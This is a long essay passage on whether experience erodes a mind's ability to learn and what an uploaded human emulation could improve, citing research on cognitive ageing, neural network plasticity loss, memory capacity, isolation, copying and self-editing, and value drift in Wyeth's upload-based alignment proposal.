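None of this shows that experience causes the decline, and one study suggests otherwise. *Age and cognitive skills* (Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues, 2025) used tests that a large sample of German adults took twice, 3.5 years apart. Average skills rose into the forties, then fell slightly in literacy and more in numeracy. This decline occurred only in people who used these skills less than average. Healthier people may choose more demanding work, so we can't conclude that use prevents decline. But if using a mind wore it out, we would expect the heaviest users to decline most. Hanson could answer that reading and arithmetic are familiar skills, and he is concerned with learning unfamiliar ones.

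Scientists who reject new theories seem to be better evidence for him. One commenter on Overcoming Bias cites the observation, usually credited to the physicist Max Planck, that old theories disappear only when their supporters die. Another replies that ageing brains and ordinary incentives could explain this. A 60-year-old physicist has a reputation built on the old theory and few years left to build another. The observation may also be exaggerated. In 1978 the philosopher David Hull and his colleagues studied how British scientists responded to Darwin's theory of evolution, and found that age explained less than a tenth of the differences in whether they accepted it.

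An emulation with 300 years ahead of it would have much more reason to retrain than a person about to retire.

### Whether old people are slow because they know more

In *The myth of cognitive decline*, Ramscar, Hendrix and colleagues (2014) argue that people do worse on many tests as they age because they have more knowledge to search. The researchers built computer models that learned as people do over a lifetime. As the models gained experience, their performance changed in many of the same ways as people's does, although nothing in the models had aged.

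Michael Ramscar, quoted in Alzheimer's Weekly, explains the idea with birthdays. One person knows two people's birthdays and almost never gets them wrong. Another knows 2,000 and is right nine times out of ten. The second person makes far more mistakes, but gets about 1,800 birthdays right and clearly doesn't have the worse memory.

Memory tests often ask people to learn pairs of words. Older people do nearly as well as younger ones on pairs that belong together, such as "baby" and "cries", but much worse on pairs such as "jury" and "eagle". Ramscar, in Medical Xpress (2014), explains that older people know much more about which words don't go together. Laplace's rule, which Yudkowsky applied to coin flips, gives a rough idea of how this could work. Someone who has come across "jury" 100 times, never with "eagle", would put the chance of "eagle" next time at 1/102. One pairing raises this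 to 2/103, or about 2%. For an older person who has come across "jury" 10,000 times, one pairing raises the chance only to about 0.02%. This smaller change is reasonable, since a long record should outweigh a single exception, but it makes an arbitrary new fact harder to learn.

Other researchers see real decline in similar results. *Referential and inferential production across the lifespan* considers Ramscar's explanation alongside two others, slower processing and a weaker ability to suppress competing words. *Semantic Representations Are Updated Across the Lifespan Reflecting Diachronic Language Change* points out that decline and lifelong learning could both change how words are linked in memory. Older people are also slower to press a button when a light comes on, a task that requires almost no searching through vocabulary. Among people of the same age, those who know more words tend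 to do better on other mental tests. This doesn't refute Ramscar, because able people probably learn more words in the first place, but it suggests that knowing a lot isn't much of a handicap.

The models show that knowledge could cause some of the slowing, but not how much. For an emulation, it matters whether that part would keep growing. Suppose an 80-year-old has a million memories and an 800-year-old emulation has ten million. If the emulation had to check every memory in turn, a search would take ten times as long. If each step could rule out half of the remaining memories, a search would take about 23 steps instead of 20. Lemire makes a similar point about Google, whose searches don't slow down in proportion to the size of the web. If human memory is closer to the second case, a mind could become very old before the slowing mattered much.

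### When old and new learning get in each other's way

Psychologists call it **interference** when one memory makes it harder to learn or recall another. In 1957 Benton Underwood compared published experiments in which people learned a list of words or syllables and tried to recall it a day later. Those who hadn't learned any other lists remembered about three-quarters of the list, while those who had already learned many remembered about a quarter.

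Not every new memory does this much damage, or adults would hardly be able to learn anything. In the 1960s Delos Wickens and his colleagues found that people who were getting worse at remembering groups of letters recovered almost completely when the experimenters switched to digits. Interference mostly affects similar material, so 300 years in one profession might be worse for an emulation's memory than 300 years spread across ten. This fits Hanson's remark on Minds Almost Meeting, his podcast with the philosopher Agnes Callard, that specialising makes it harder to adapt to something else later.

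Understanding also reduces interference. In 1974 the psychologist John Anderson had people memorise sentences such as "A hippie is in the park". The more sentences they had learned about a person or place, the longer they took to recognise one of them. Later experiments found that the delay shrinks or disappears when the facts fit together into a story or theme, which may explain why an expert on the Roman Empire isn't slow to recall facts about it.

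A learner that stays open to new information can easily lose what it already knows. To see why, suppose a mind keeps an estimate *x* of something, such as how long a journey takes, and each new observation *y* moves the estimate a fraction *a* of the way towards it:

new x = (1 − a)x + ay.

This simple learner can give new evidence more weight only by giving old evidence less. If each new observation gets a weight of *a*, the original estimate keeps a weight of (1 − *a*)ᵏ after *k* observations. With *a* = 0.01, the old estimate still has 82% of the weight after twenty new journeys, so the mind will take a long time to adjust if someone builds a motorway. With *a* = 0.1, the old estimate has only 12%, so the mind adapts quickly, but a few unusual days can distort an estimate built over years.

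Stephen Grossberg, who builds mathematical models of the brain, called this the **stability–plasticity dilemma**, where plasticity is the ability to change through learning. The dilemma is less severe in a system whose parts learn at different speeds. In 1995 James McClelland and his colleagues proposed that the hippocampus learns new events quickly, while the cortex learns slowly from repeated replays, many of them during sleep. The cortex can then mix in new memories without overwriting old ones. An emulation would need to copy this process as well as the connections between neurons, and it would probably still have to sleep.

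### Artificial networks that stop learning

Artificial neural networks don't age, so researchers can use them to test whether learning alone reduces the ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks to tell two kinds of picture apart, then two new kinds, and so on thousands of times. In an early version of the paper, accuracy fell from 89% on one of the first tasks to 77% on the 2,000th. Guessing would give 50%, and a very simple network without hidden layers also scored about 77%.

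Each test was on the newest task, so the network had become worse at learning and wasn't just forgetting old tasks. Many of its units had stopped responding to any input, others did much the same job as each other, and some connections had grown very strong. This supports Hanson's view that experience alone can make a system inflexible.

But the same experiments are evidence against his view that preventing it takes a lot of resources. Dohare and colleagues kept the networks learning by continually resetting a tiny fraction of the least useful units to random values. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, found that several separate mechanisms cause the problem. Combining two standard techniques, which keep signals and connection strengths within bounds, prevented much of it.

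Large language models may have a related problem. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a small model, one initially trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, and the other on 3 trillion. After further training to follow instructions, the version with more initial training did over 2% worse on several tests. This harm seems small compared with the benefit of initial training, without which the model could hardly have learned to follow instructions at all.

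The comparison with brains is loose. Brains continually form and remove connections, and they have ways of keeping neurons from becoming too active or falling silent, so they may already do something like the resetting. Dohare's networks also had to learn a series of tasks in which each had unusually little to do with the one before. The experiments show that some learning systems lose their ability to learn and that a simple remedy can stop this, but they can't show whether a human brain would lose that ability after 200 years, or 20,000.

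### How long a brain would take to fill

A mind might also run out of room. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much people remember from how well they recognised text, pictures and other material they had seen. He found that they retain about 2 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Over 16 waking hours a day, this comes to

2 × 16 × 3,600 × 365 ≈ 42 million bits a year.

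For the brain's capacity, we can use a study by Thomas Bartol and his colleagues from 2015. They reconstructed a tiny piece of rat brain in three dimensions and looked for pairs of synapses, the connections between neurons, that joined the same two cells. Both members of such a pair should have had the same history, and they turned out to be almost identical in size. From the small differences, the researchers calculated that synapses come in at least 26 distinguishable sizes. One synapse could therefore store log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. At this rate, the brain's 10¹⁴ or so synapses would take

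(10¹⁴ × 4.7) / 42 million ≈ 11 million years

to fill.

This figure is almost certainly far too high. Many synapses control movement or process what we see, and a mind can't use them to store life events without losing those abilities. The brain also has to be able to recall memories from partial reminders, which takes much more room than storing digits in order. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a simple network that recalls a whole pattern when given part of it. Such a network with 1,000 neurons can store about 138 random patterns of 1,000 bits each, or about 0.14 bits for each of its roughly one million connections.

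| Assumption, each added to the one above | Time to fill |
|---|---|
| 4.7 bits per synapse, every synapse available | 11 million years |
| 0.14 bits per synapse, as in Hopfield's network | 330,000 years |
| Only 1% of synapses available for new memories | 3,300 years |
| Ten times as much storage needed for each bit remembered | 330 years |

The last two assumptions are guesses, and the brain isn't a Hopfield network. But the table shows that a few reasonable-looking corrections can reduce the estimate from millions of years to centuries, so the calculation gives little assurance that an emulation wouldn't run out of room for memories.

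Hopfield's network also shows how retrieval could fail before storage runs out. Beyond about 138 patterns, the patterns begin to blur together, and soon the network can hardly recall any of them, old or new, although its synapses could hold far more information.

People avoid running out of room for memories partly by forgetting. Suppose someone stores one year's worth of memories each year and loses 5% of all their memories annually. The total follows the compounding formula with r = 0.95, so it never exceeds 20 years' worth, however long they live. After a century, less than 1% of any given year would remain. Human forgetting is less uniform than this. In 1984 Harry Bahrick reported that people who had studied Spanish at school lost much of it within a few years but kept a good part of the rest for decades. A 500-year-old would probably remember some of their youth clearly, with large gaps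 around it.

### Isolation at a thousand times normal speed

Isolation might harm an emulation long before its memory was full. If it ran at 1,000 times normal speed, waiting one minute for an ordinary person's answer would feel like waiting almost 17 hours. It would in effect be alone unless others ran at a similar speed.

The longest experiments on isolation last less than two years. In the Mars-500 project, six men spent 520 days in a mock spacecraft in Moscow. Mathias Basner and his colleagues reported that two of the men had no psychological or sleep problems, while another had symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks. The two most stressed men accounted for 85% of the conflicts the crew reported. In 2019 Alexander Stahn and his colleagues reported that part of the hippocampus had shrunk by about 7%, compared with a control group, in nine people who had spent 14 months at an Antarctic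 station. With so few people, the researchers couldn't tell whether loneliness, monotony or something else about the station was responsible.

People who are completely alone also react very differently from one another. Michel Siffre spent 205 days in a Texas cave in 1972 and became depressed, complained of a failing memory and thought about suicide. Beatriz Flamini spent 500 days in a Spanish cave, came out in 2023 believing that far less time had passed, and said she had enjoyed it. Both were volunteers who could have left at any time, unlike prisoners in solitary confinement, many of whom report anxiety, confusion and hallucinations. A study in Colorado found that most prisoners in solitary didn't get worse over a year, but critics doubt that its comparison groups were sound.

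These studies are a good reason to expect that an emulation running alone would often suffer, and perhaps become mentally ill, within a few subjective years. We can't infer much from them about an emulation that has company. Hanson expects emulations to live in dense cities and work in teams. He calculates that two emulations running at 1,000 times normal speed could meet in virtual reality without noticeable delays if their hardware was no more than 15 kilometres apart. An early emulation might have no one like itself to talk to except its own copies, and nobody knows how well that would work.

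### Whether endless life would be boring

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that even a healthy person with good company would eventually lose interest in life. He took the title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whom an elixir has kept at age 42 for 300 years. She has become cold and indifferent and refuses to take the elixir again.

Williams thinks people go on living because of what he calls categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a novel or see their daughter grow up. These desires give a person a reason to stay alive, unlike a desire for food and warmth only as long as one is alive. He argues that a person with a fixed character has a limited supply of categorical desires, and that everything that could happen and make sense to them would eventually have happened. Elina might find new interests if her character changed. But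 Williams thinks a future life should appeal to a person only if it is clearly their own and suits the aims they have now, so a succession of new characters wouldn't give her what she wanted.

John Martin Fischer replied in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994) that Williams overlooks pleasures that people can repeat. People return to good food, sex, music and prayer throughout their lives, and they don't get tired of them if they leave enough time in between. Other pleasures do exhaust themselves, so a person who climbs a mountain only to prove that they can has no reason to climb it again. Fischer also points out that people change their interests during ordinary lives without feeling that somebody else has taken over.

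Williams's supporters can answer that a good dinner isn't a reason to live another century. This seems right about a single dinner, but less obviously right about a life full of music, friends and work. Forgetting also supports Fischer's view, since someone who has forgotten a novel can enjoy it again. And the world would keep producing new things to be curious about, unless a fast emulation used them up more quickly than everyone else could make them.

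The evidence from ordinary lives slightly favours Fischer. In 2017 Alycia Chin and her colleagues analysed over a million reports from nearly 4,000 American adults about what they were doing and feeling, and found that younger adults were bored more often than older ones. But 60-year-olds know their time is limited, which may make them value it more, and nobody has lived long enough to show whether people would be bored after two centuries.

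Elina's indifference would hinder self-improvement even if her intelligence were intact. Learning takes effort, and a mind that no longer wanted anything would have little reason to make that effort.

### Repeating oneself or becoming someone else

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge argues in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that a very long life would require a mind to grow. If its capacity stayed the same, after a few thousand years it would look "more like a repeating tape loop than ...". If it grew enough to avoid this, it might eventually have little in common with the person it used to be. Vinge also doubts that speed alone would help, and asks whether a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years would ever reach a human insight. He guesses that a human mind running perhaps a million times faster than normal would burn out within a few weeks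 of outside time. Three weeks at that speed would be about 57,000 subjective years.

In a strict sense, an unchanging mind must repeat itself. A computer with *n* bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states, so if it runs by fixed rules and receives nothing from outside, it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat the same cycle forever. But even with 100 bits, at a billion states per second, this could take about 40 trillion years, and new information from outside would break the cycle. Vinge must therefore mean a looser kind of repetition, such as having the same arguments, jokes and ideas again and again. Some people do this at 60 and others still don't at 90, so his figure of a few thousand years can only be a guess.

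How troubling it would be for a mind to change almost completely over centuries depends on what someone wants from survival. A woman of 50 may share few interests with the girl she was at eight, but most people wouldn't say that the girl had died. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters is a chain of overlapping memories, intentions and character traits. A mind could keep such a chain for 10,000 years even if it ended up with almost nothing in common with the mind it started as. People who care more about their present values than about the chain would have reason to worry about their values drifting, or to want a way to return to an earlier copy of their mind.

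Vinge's two outcomes can also occur together. At the steady 5% rate of forgetting, an emulation with fixed capacity would forget nearly all of its first century by age 300. It could keep telling the same stories while remembering almost nothing of the person who was scanned.

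## What an uploaded person could and could not improve

An emulation afraid of losing its younger self could keep a saved copy, which no human can do. It could also run faster, make more copies, connect itself to new tools and change its own neurons. Any of these might help it get more done, but most would not improve its reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

### How close anyone is to emulating a person

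Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as an emulation only if it behaves as the brain does for the same internal reasons. Biologists have mapped all the connections in the brains of roundworms and fruit flies, but the largest piece of human brain they have mapped in such detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. They have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in that piece. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes the nearest thing to a model of a whole human brain, which researchers at Fudan University ran in 2024 on 14,000 graphics processors. The model included all 86 billion neurons, but the researchers had to guess the wiring from a coarse MRI scan. It simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of normal speed.

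Claims about uploaded flies have gone beyond the evidence. The company Eon Systems says it has connected an emulated fly brain to a virtual body, but it hadn't released the new part of the work, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. After people online made virtual flies play video games, Mineault (2026) explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly. A wiring map gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not how strong each one is or how long a signal takes to cross it. Stanford researchers plan to spend five years collecting data to train a "digital twin" of the human brain, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it will work or be useful. Asimov Press and Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*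 both predict that a human emulation will take a few decades.

The most important missing piece for self-improvement is learning. An emulation whose connections never changed could perhaps hold a conversation, but it couldn't learn from it. Asimov Press lists changes in wiring among the necessary parts of an emulation and says no existing model has all of those parts. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* criticizes the 2025 report for having no plausible plan to discover how neurons change over minutes, hours and days. Proposals for self-improving emulations assume that somebody has solved this problem.

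### More time for the same mind

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) surveys what a mind could gain from running on a computer. Speed is the simplest gain. A mind that ran only 10% faster than its rivals would have more than an extra month to think each year.

| Speed compared with a brain | Calendar time for a subjective century | How long a one-minute wait feels |
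|---|---|---|
| 1/120 | 12,000 years | half a second |
| 1 | 100 years | 1 minute |
| 100 | 1 year | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 36.5 days | about 17 hours |
| 10,000 | 3.65 days | about a week |
| 1,000,000 | about 53 minutes | about 1.9 years |

Running faster gives an uploaded person more time to draw diagrams, practise and look things up, which increases skill and knowledge without raising capacity. Speed can be mistaken for capacity because it improves performance when time is limited. A chess player with a thousand times as long for each move will play better, and a fast emulation would do very well on any timed test. But someone who loses track of an argument with five parts will still lose track of it at 1,000 times normal speed.

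Speed could still compound. Suppose a team of emulations needs two years of its own time to design a computer twice as fast, and then moves onto it. The first design takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

This is the compounding formula with *r* = 0.5, but here the waiting times shrink, so the team's speed would pass any limit before the four years were up. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and argues that it and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other.

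Sotala expects the time needed to build the computers to be one possible bottleneck. If a factory needs three months for each new machine, however fast the designers think, the team's speed can't double more than four times a year. Recent computers have also gained more from having many processors than from having faster ones, and this only helps with work that the processors can share. If they can share a fraction *f* of the work, *n* processors are

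1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

times as fast as one, a rule known as Amdahl's law. With *f* = 0.95, even a million processors are less than 20 times as fast. Much of a brain's work happens in parallel, so an emulation might do better than this, but a neuron can't respond before its signals arrive.

### A century in 36.5 days

If Hanson is right that experience eventually makes a mind inflexible, speed brings the problem closer. Suppose a mind is useful for one subjective century. At 1,000 times normal speed it reaches that limit in

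100 × 365 / 1,000 = 36.5 days.

An emulation that started work on 1 January would be past its peak by 6 February. Running it ten times faster would produce the same amount of useful thinking in under four days.

One way around this is to save a copy of the emulation at the start of the century and restart from it at the end, which would be possible ten times in a calendar year. The restored mind is as flexible as it was the first time, but it remembers nothing of the century. Left alone, it might spend the next 36.5 days making the same discoveries again.

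Saving a later copy doesn't avoid the trade-off. A copy from year 60 has 60 years of learning but only 40 useful years left. The owner could restart it from year 60 many times and get a lot of expert work from it, but no copy would have more than a century of experience, and what each one learned after year 60 would still disappear with it.

Each copy must therefore pass on its progress through something outside the mind, such as notes. Suppose it takes five years to study the results of a century's research, and each new copy must study everything before it starts work. The first copy does 100 years of research. The second studies for 5 years and does 95 years of research, and the third does 90.25. The total follows the compounding formula with *g* = 100 and *r* = 0.95. After ten copies, or one calendar year, the total is about 803 years of research instead of 1,000, and it never exceeds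 2,000 years, however many copies follow.

This is the burden of knowledge again, and scientists already use the remedies. Halving the time needed to study the notes would raise the ceiling to 4,000 years. If copies specialised, none of them would have to read everything. Notes also leave out much of what a skilled person does, and in Henrich's model a hard skill declines when there is only one learner in each generation.

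An old copy could also stay on for a while to teach its replacement. It would have an unusual advantage as a teacher, because it was once identical to its student and would remember which explanations had worked. Even so, the emulation would be improving much as a civilisation does, with schools, libraries and a division of labour, although everyone involved would have started as the same person.

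### Many copies of one person

Copying an uploaded person would take much less time and money than raising a child, which takes two or three decades and costs an American family over $200,000, according to Sotala's paper. An employer who needed 1,000 physicists could copy the best one 1,000 times. None of the copies would be better at physics than the original, but together they would achieve far more than 1,000 ordinary physicists, because a small share of scientists produces much of the scientific output.

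The copies would also share the original's blind spots. If the original is sure that an approach is hopeless, all 1,000 may ignore it. They could learn to think less alike by studying different subjects and working apart for a few years, but then they would have the usual trouble understanding one another.

It would help a great deal if one copy could learn a skill and give it directly to the rest. Sotala suggests that minds could share skills as self-contained modules, to the extent that a skill can be separated from the rest of the mind. That might be difficult. SF's skill with digits, for example, depended on thousands of facts about running times that he had learned over many years. Two recent copies of SF would both know those facts, so a transfer between them is easier to imagine than one between strangers. But if the copies had spent 50 years apart, each might have changed the same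 connections for different purposes, and nobody knows whether a computer could combine the changes without damaging both skills.

#### Short lives by contract or by loyalty

Hanson and Carl Shulman both expect an economy of emulations to make copies, use them briefly and end them. Hanson calls these copies "spurs". In *The Age of Em*, a spur does a task, perhaps for a few hours, and then ends or retires to a slow speed that is cheap to run.

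Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests saving an emulation regularly to find the moment when it works best. For each short task, the emulation's owner can start a copy from that moment, let it do the work and delete it. If an ordinary emulation works eight hours a day at an average of 70% of its best, a computer that ran fresh copies at their best all day would get 24/(8 × 0.7), or about 4.3, times as much done. For a longer job, the owner could first let one copy learn what the job requires, then save it again.

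Most people wouldn't want to be deleted after an hour. Shulman argues that competition would favour emulations who didn't mind, and that related copies would form **superorganisms**, groups whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He points out that people already disagree about what survival requires. A survey asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Over a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies.

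In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a blog post, Hanson replies that ordinary contracts, trade and property rights would achieve most of this. Before being copied, an em could agree to the terms of the copy's life, including that it would end when the copy could no longer pay for its hardware. Hanson observes that farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't feed them, and they didn't need to be devoted to a superorganism. He also thinks shared values are hard to maintain in large groups. Firms and teams manage it better than nations do, and a mind bred for loyalty might lose some mental agility.

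Hanson's other objection matters more for self-improvement. If only one central em survives and its copies are short-lived, no mind retains what the copies learn on the job. If the copies last longer and adapt to different jobs, they may be hard to merge afterwards. An em who is best on average across all the jobs may be worse at each one than a specialist.

Shulman offers a partial answer. He would also use copies to test methods of education. His superorganism teaches thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keeps those that do best, and makes the next generation from them. The new copies already have what the best ones learned in their brains, so they don't need notes. But if each round takes ten subjective years, the tenth generation will have a century of experience, and on Hanson's view it will be ready to retire. The improved teaching methods will outlast that generation,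 because the superorganism can use them on a young copy.

Contracts may well be enough to organise the copies, but neither contracts nor a superorganism would make an individual copy more capable than good training would. Whether the result counts as a mind improving itself depends on whether a superorganism of one person's copies is one mind. The copies share a past and perhaps their aims, but each still has to find out what the others know by asking or reading, as people do.

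### Tools inside the head

An emulation could use tools more easily than a person because it wouldn't need a keyboard or a screen. It could use a calculator to work out 347 × 68 just by thinking of the question. But the calculator would still be a cognitive tool, and the emulation would be no better at arithmetic without it. An emulation running at 1,000 times normal speed would also need faster tools, because a search that takes an ordinary computer one second would feel like a wait of nearly 17 minutes.

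Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, thinks an emulation could safely write its own software if it understood why the software worked. He doubts such tools would be enough for it to compete with other kinds of artificial intelligence. The emulation would also have to become more rational, which would change the person.

Some additions would be hard to classify as either tools or improvements to the mind itself. Suppose an emulation had an extra memory store that let it keep fifty items in mind as easily as it now keeps four. It would find mental arithmetic, long sentences and complicated plans easier, as we would expect if its capacity had increased. But adding the store would mean editing the mind, and the designer would have to know how the brain represents an item and how it decides what to attend to. A calculator can be useful without any of that knowledge.

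### Editing without understanding

Programmers name the parts of a program and write comments to explain them, but a brain comes with no such explanations. An upload could look up the strength of any connection in its own brain without knowing what the connection was for. Sotala therefore expects self-modification to be harder for uploads than for an artificial mind designed to be easy to change.

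Some edits would need relatively little understanding. An emulation could imitate the effect of a drug by making certain receptors respond more strongly, and, unlike a pill, the edit wouldn't wear off or damage the liver. Another edit might remove the effects of fatigue. A more ambitious edit would add a new part to the brain. Yudkowsky has suggested a "codic cortex" that would process computer programs as the visual cortex processes scenes. A blue cup looks blue in yellow or red light, although different light reaches the eye. In the same way, someone with a codic cortex might see at a glance that two very different programs do the same calculation, something programmers now have to work out.

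Better algorithms have sometimes sped up computing more than better hardware has. Sotala cites a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. Engineers could check each new algorithm because they knew exactly what a correct answer was, but nobody could check a new algorithm for good judgement that way.

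#### Trials on copies

An emulation could also try changes without understanding them, much as people improved the wheel in Derex's experiment. Shulman proposes making many copies, altering each one differently and seeing which does best.

These experiments would be much better than any training study on people. The control group would be unaltered copies of the same person at the same moment, so every difference between the groups would come from the alteration or from what happened afterwards. Researchers could repeat a test without any benefit from practice by first restoring the copy. They could also look for slow damage, since following an altered copy for a subjective century would take 36.5 days.

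Chance results would still mislead the researchers. If 1,000 altered copies take a test and none of the alterations has any effect, the best score will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average by chance. The researchers would therefore have to retest the top scorers on different problems. Alterations can also interact, so the researchers would need to test them in combination. With 20 possible changes, each either made or not, there are about a million combinations, and with 40 there are about a trillion. Without a theory to guide them, trials can explore only a tiny part of the possible changes to a brain with 86 billion neurons.

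#### How much an edit could gain

The case for optimism is that editing gives uploaded people the access to their own brains that people have always lacked. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* assumes that a complete emulation could raise its own intelligence by modifying itself. A simple alteration can sometimes help, since Tsien's mice learned better after a change to one part of a receptor. An edit might even postpone the end of the useful century. If a brain becomes rigid partly because of the mesh around its neurons, an emulation could remove some of the mesh, as Pizzorusso's enzyme did in rats.

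Pessimists can ask why evolution hasn't made these changes already. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg recommended this question in 2009 as a test for proposed enhancements, and thought the answer was sometimes reassuring. For example, a larger brain needs more food and makes birth more dangerous, but neither would matter to an emulation. Changes that evolution rejected for those reasons may be the most promising ones to try. Changes that would have had no drawbacks for our ancestors are less promising, because we would probably have them already if they were easy and useful. Many are likely to do harm. For instance, mutations that make neurons respond more readily can cause epilepsy.

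A larger brain might not help much either. Sotala cites the correlation between brain size and intelligence as a reason to think extra parallel hardware could make a mind more intelligent. In people, this correlation is weak. A 2015 meta-analysis by Pietschnig and colleagues put it at about 0.24, which means that brain size is associated with only about 6% of the variation in test scores. The extra neurons would also need connections, and nobody knows how to wire them into an adult's cortex so that they improve thinking.

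How much an uploaded person could improve also depends on the structure of intelligence. Sotala suggests that the core of intelligence might be explained by a compact theory like relativity, in which case somebody who discovered the theory could make large improvements. Or it might be a collection of special tricks, each of which has to be improved separately.

A search with good controls would probably find some useful edits, because no person is the best possible version of themselves. Whether the gains would compound is much less clear. Sotala points out that improving the part of a mind that designs new parts would have a disproportionate effect. But in a blind search, progress depends mainly on the number of trials, and hence on hardware. A cleverer emulation wouldn't get through the trials any faster, so it would have an advantage only if it could learn from the results how the brain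 works and choose better alterations to test.

#### The copies that get worse

Shulman expects most alterations to leave the copies cognitively impaired or mentally ill. He says the search for improvements is practical only if researchers can delete these copies and reuse the hardware.

Suppose researchers alter 1,000 copies, follow each for one subjective year, and make 900 of them ill. Running at 1,000 times normal speed, the copies would accumulate 900 subjective years of illness in less than nine hours. Nobody knows whether an emulation would be conscious, but a faithful copy would say that it was suffering, and would say so for the same internal reasons as the original person. Sandberg proposed in 2014 that researchers should assume an emulation has the same mental properties as the brain it copies, unless they have evidence against it. On that principle, the trial would be far worse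 than anything an ethics committee would allow on human volunteers.

The original person could consent before the copying, and each copy would remember having agreed. That gives the copy some protection, but less than volunteers in medical research have, because they can also leave. Deleting a copy isn't the same as letting a volunteer go home, and a copy that becomes too confused to understand the experiment can't confirm its consent. Researchers could reduce the harm by stopping at the first sign of distress and storing the copy until they could treat it. They could also keep the trials short, but would then miss any damage that took years to appear.

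Much of the suffering might have no scientific purpose. One commenter on Wyeth's proposal warns that people could run private servers full of emulations and do whatever they like to them, undetected. The commenter adds that people can sometimes overthrow a government that abuses them, but emulations on someone else's hardware couldn't. Wyeth answers that people would do a great deal of planning once uploading became practical, and that the first emulations could help shape the rules. The commenter wasn't reassured and wanted a plan before anyone had such power over emulations.

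### Staying sane and keeping one's values

Wyeth's proposal is mainly about making powerful artificial intelligence safe. He suggests building a program that learns to imitate a particular person, using recordings from the person's brain, until it is in effect an upload. He expects a typical upload to care at least a little about the original person and want them to survive, because it begins with the same attachments.

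Wyeth concedes that this could fail. An upload running 10,000 times faster than everything around it might go insane, although he thinks any competent plan would avoid this. He also expects a single upload to drift away from the original unless it kept studying her to remember what she wanted. He thinks recursive self-improvement is very hard, and guesses that human brains can't naturally do it quickly. He would rather see the world pause more dangerous kinds of AI so that researchers could work on the problem as emulations, at perhaps 100 times their present speed.

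One commenter replied that his values had changed over the past ten years, so a much faster copy of him would soon diverge. At 1,000 times normal speed, the copy would live through ten years in less than four days. Wyeth answered that people usually approve of how their values have changed. The commenter thought this was mostly a tautology, since people judge by the values they have now. He thought the earlier self's approval was what mattered, and he could imagine centuries of drift producing a version of himself that he would find horrifying.

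Wyeth said that his past self would approve of him, and that values become more stable after childhood. The commenter replied that people are bad at predicting what they will want, and there is some evidence for this. In a 2013 study of over 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, Jordi Quoidbach and his colleagues found that people of every age tended to report more change in the past ten years than they expected in the next ten.

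How far a person's values would drift over centuries depends on how they change. If each decade pushed them a little in a random direction, the drift would typically grow with the square root of time, so a person would drift about ten times as far in 1,000 years as in ten. If every decade pushed in the same direction, they would drift 100 times as far. If something kept pulling them back towards a stable temperament, the drift might level off. Human lives are too short to distinguish these patterns with much confidence.

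An imperfect emulation would have another reason to drift. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that if an emulation's builders used machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge of the brain, it might behave just like the person for 30 seconds at a time but learn from experience in an inhuman way. It would then gradually become less like the person, and a short test wouldn't reveal the problem.

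Editing adds the risk that a mind will damage its own motives. In Sotala's example, an upload who can't bear the death of his friends gives himself the delusion that they are still alive. Afterwards he doesn't want to undo the change, because as far as he knows nothing is wrong.

Competition could make people accept such risks. Another commenter imagined one company that used only faithful uploads and a rival that gave its minds a working memory of a million items, which made them much less human. Wyeth hoped that regulation would stop the rival, or that emulations would learn to improve themselves without losing their values. Shulman had described the same danger in 2010. If a change makes emulations more productive but also more likely to go insane or change their values, emulations that refuse it may not earn enough to pay for their hardware.

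Shulman's own remedy for drift is to replace each copy after a short time with a fresh one from the same saved state. This keeps the copy's values fixed but erases everything it has learned, including any good reasons it found for changing its mind. A less drastic method would be to let the older mind continue and occasionally wake a saved copy to examine it. The younger copy would notice a delusion about dead friends and could veto an edit that looked dangerous.

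It might also veto improvements. Wyeth's critic said that a four- or five-year-old would want the adult to spend much more money on sweets and toys.
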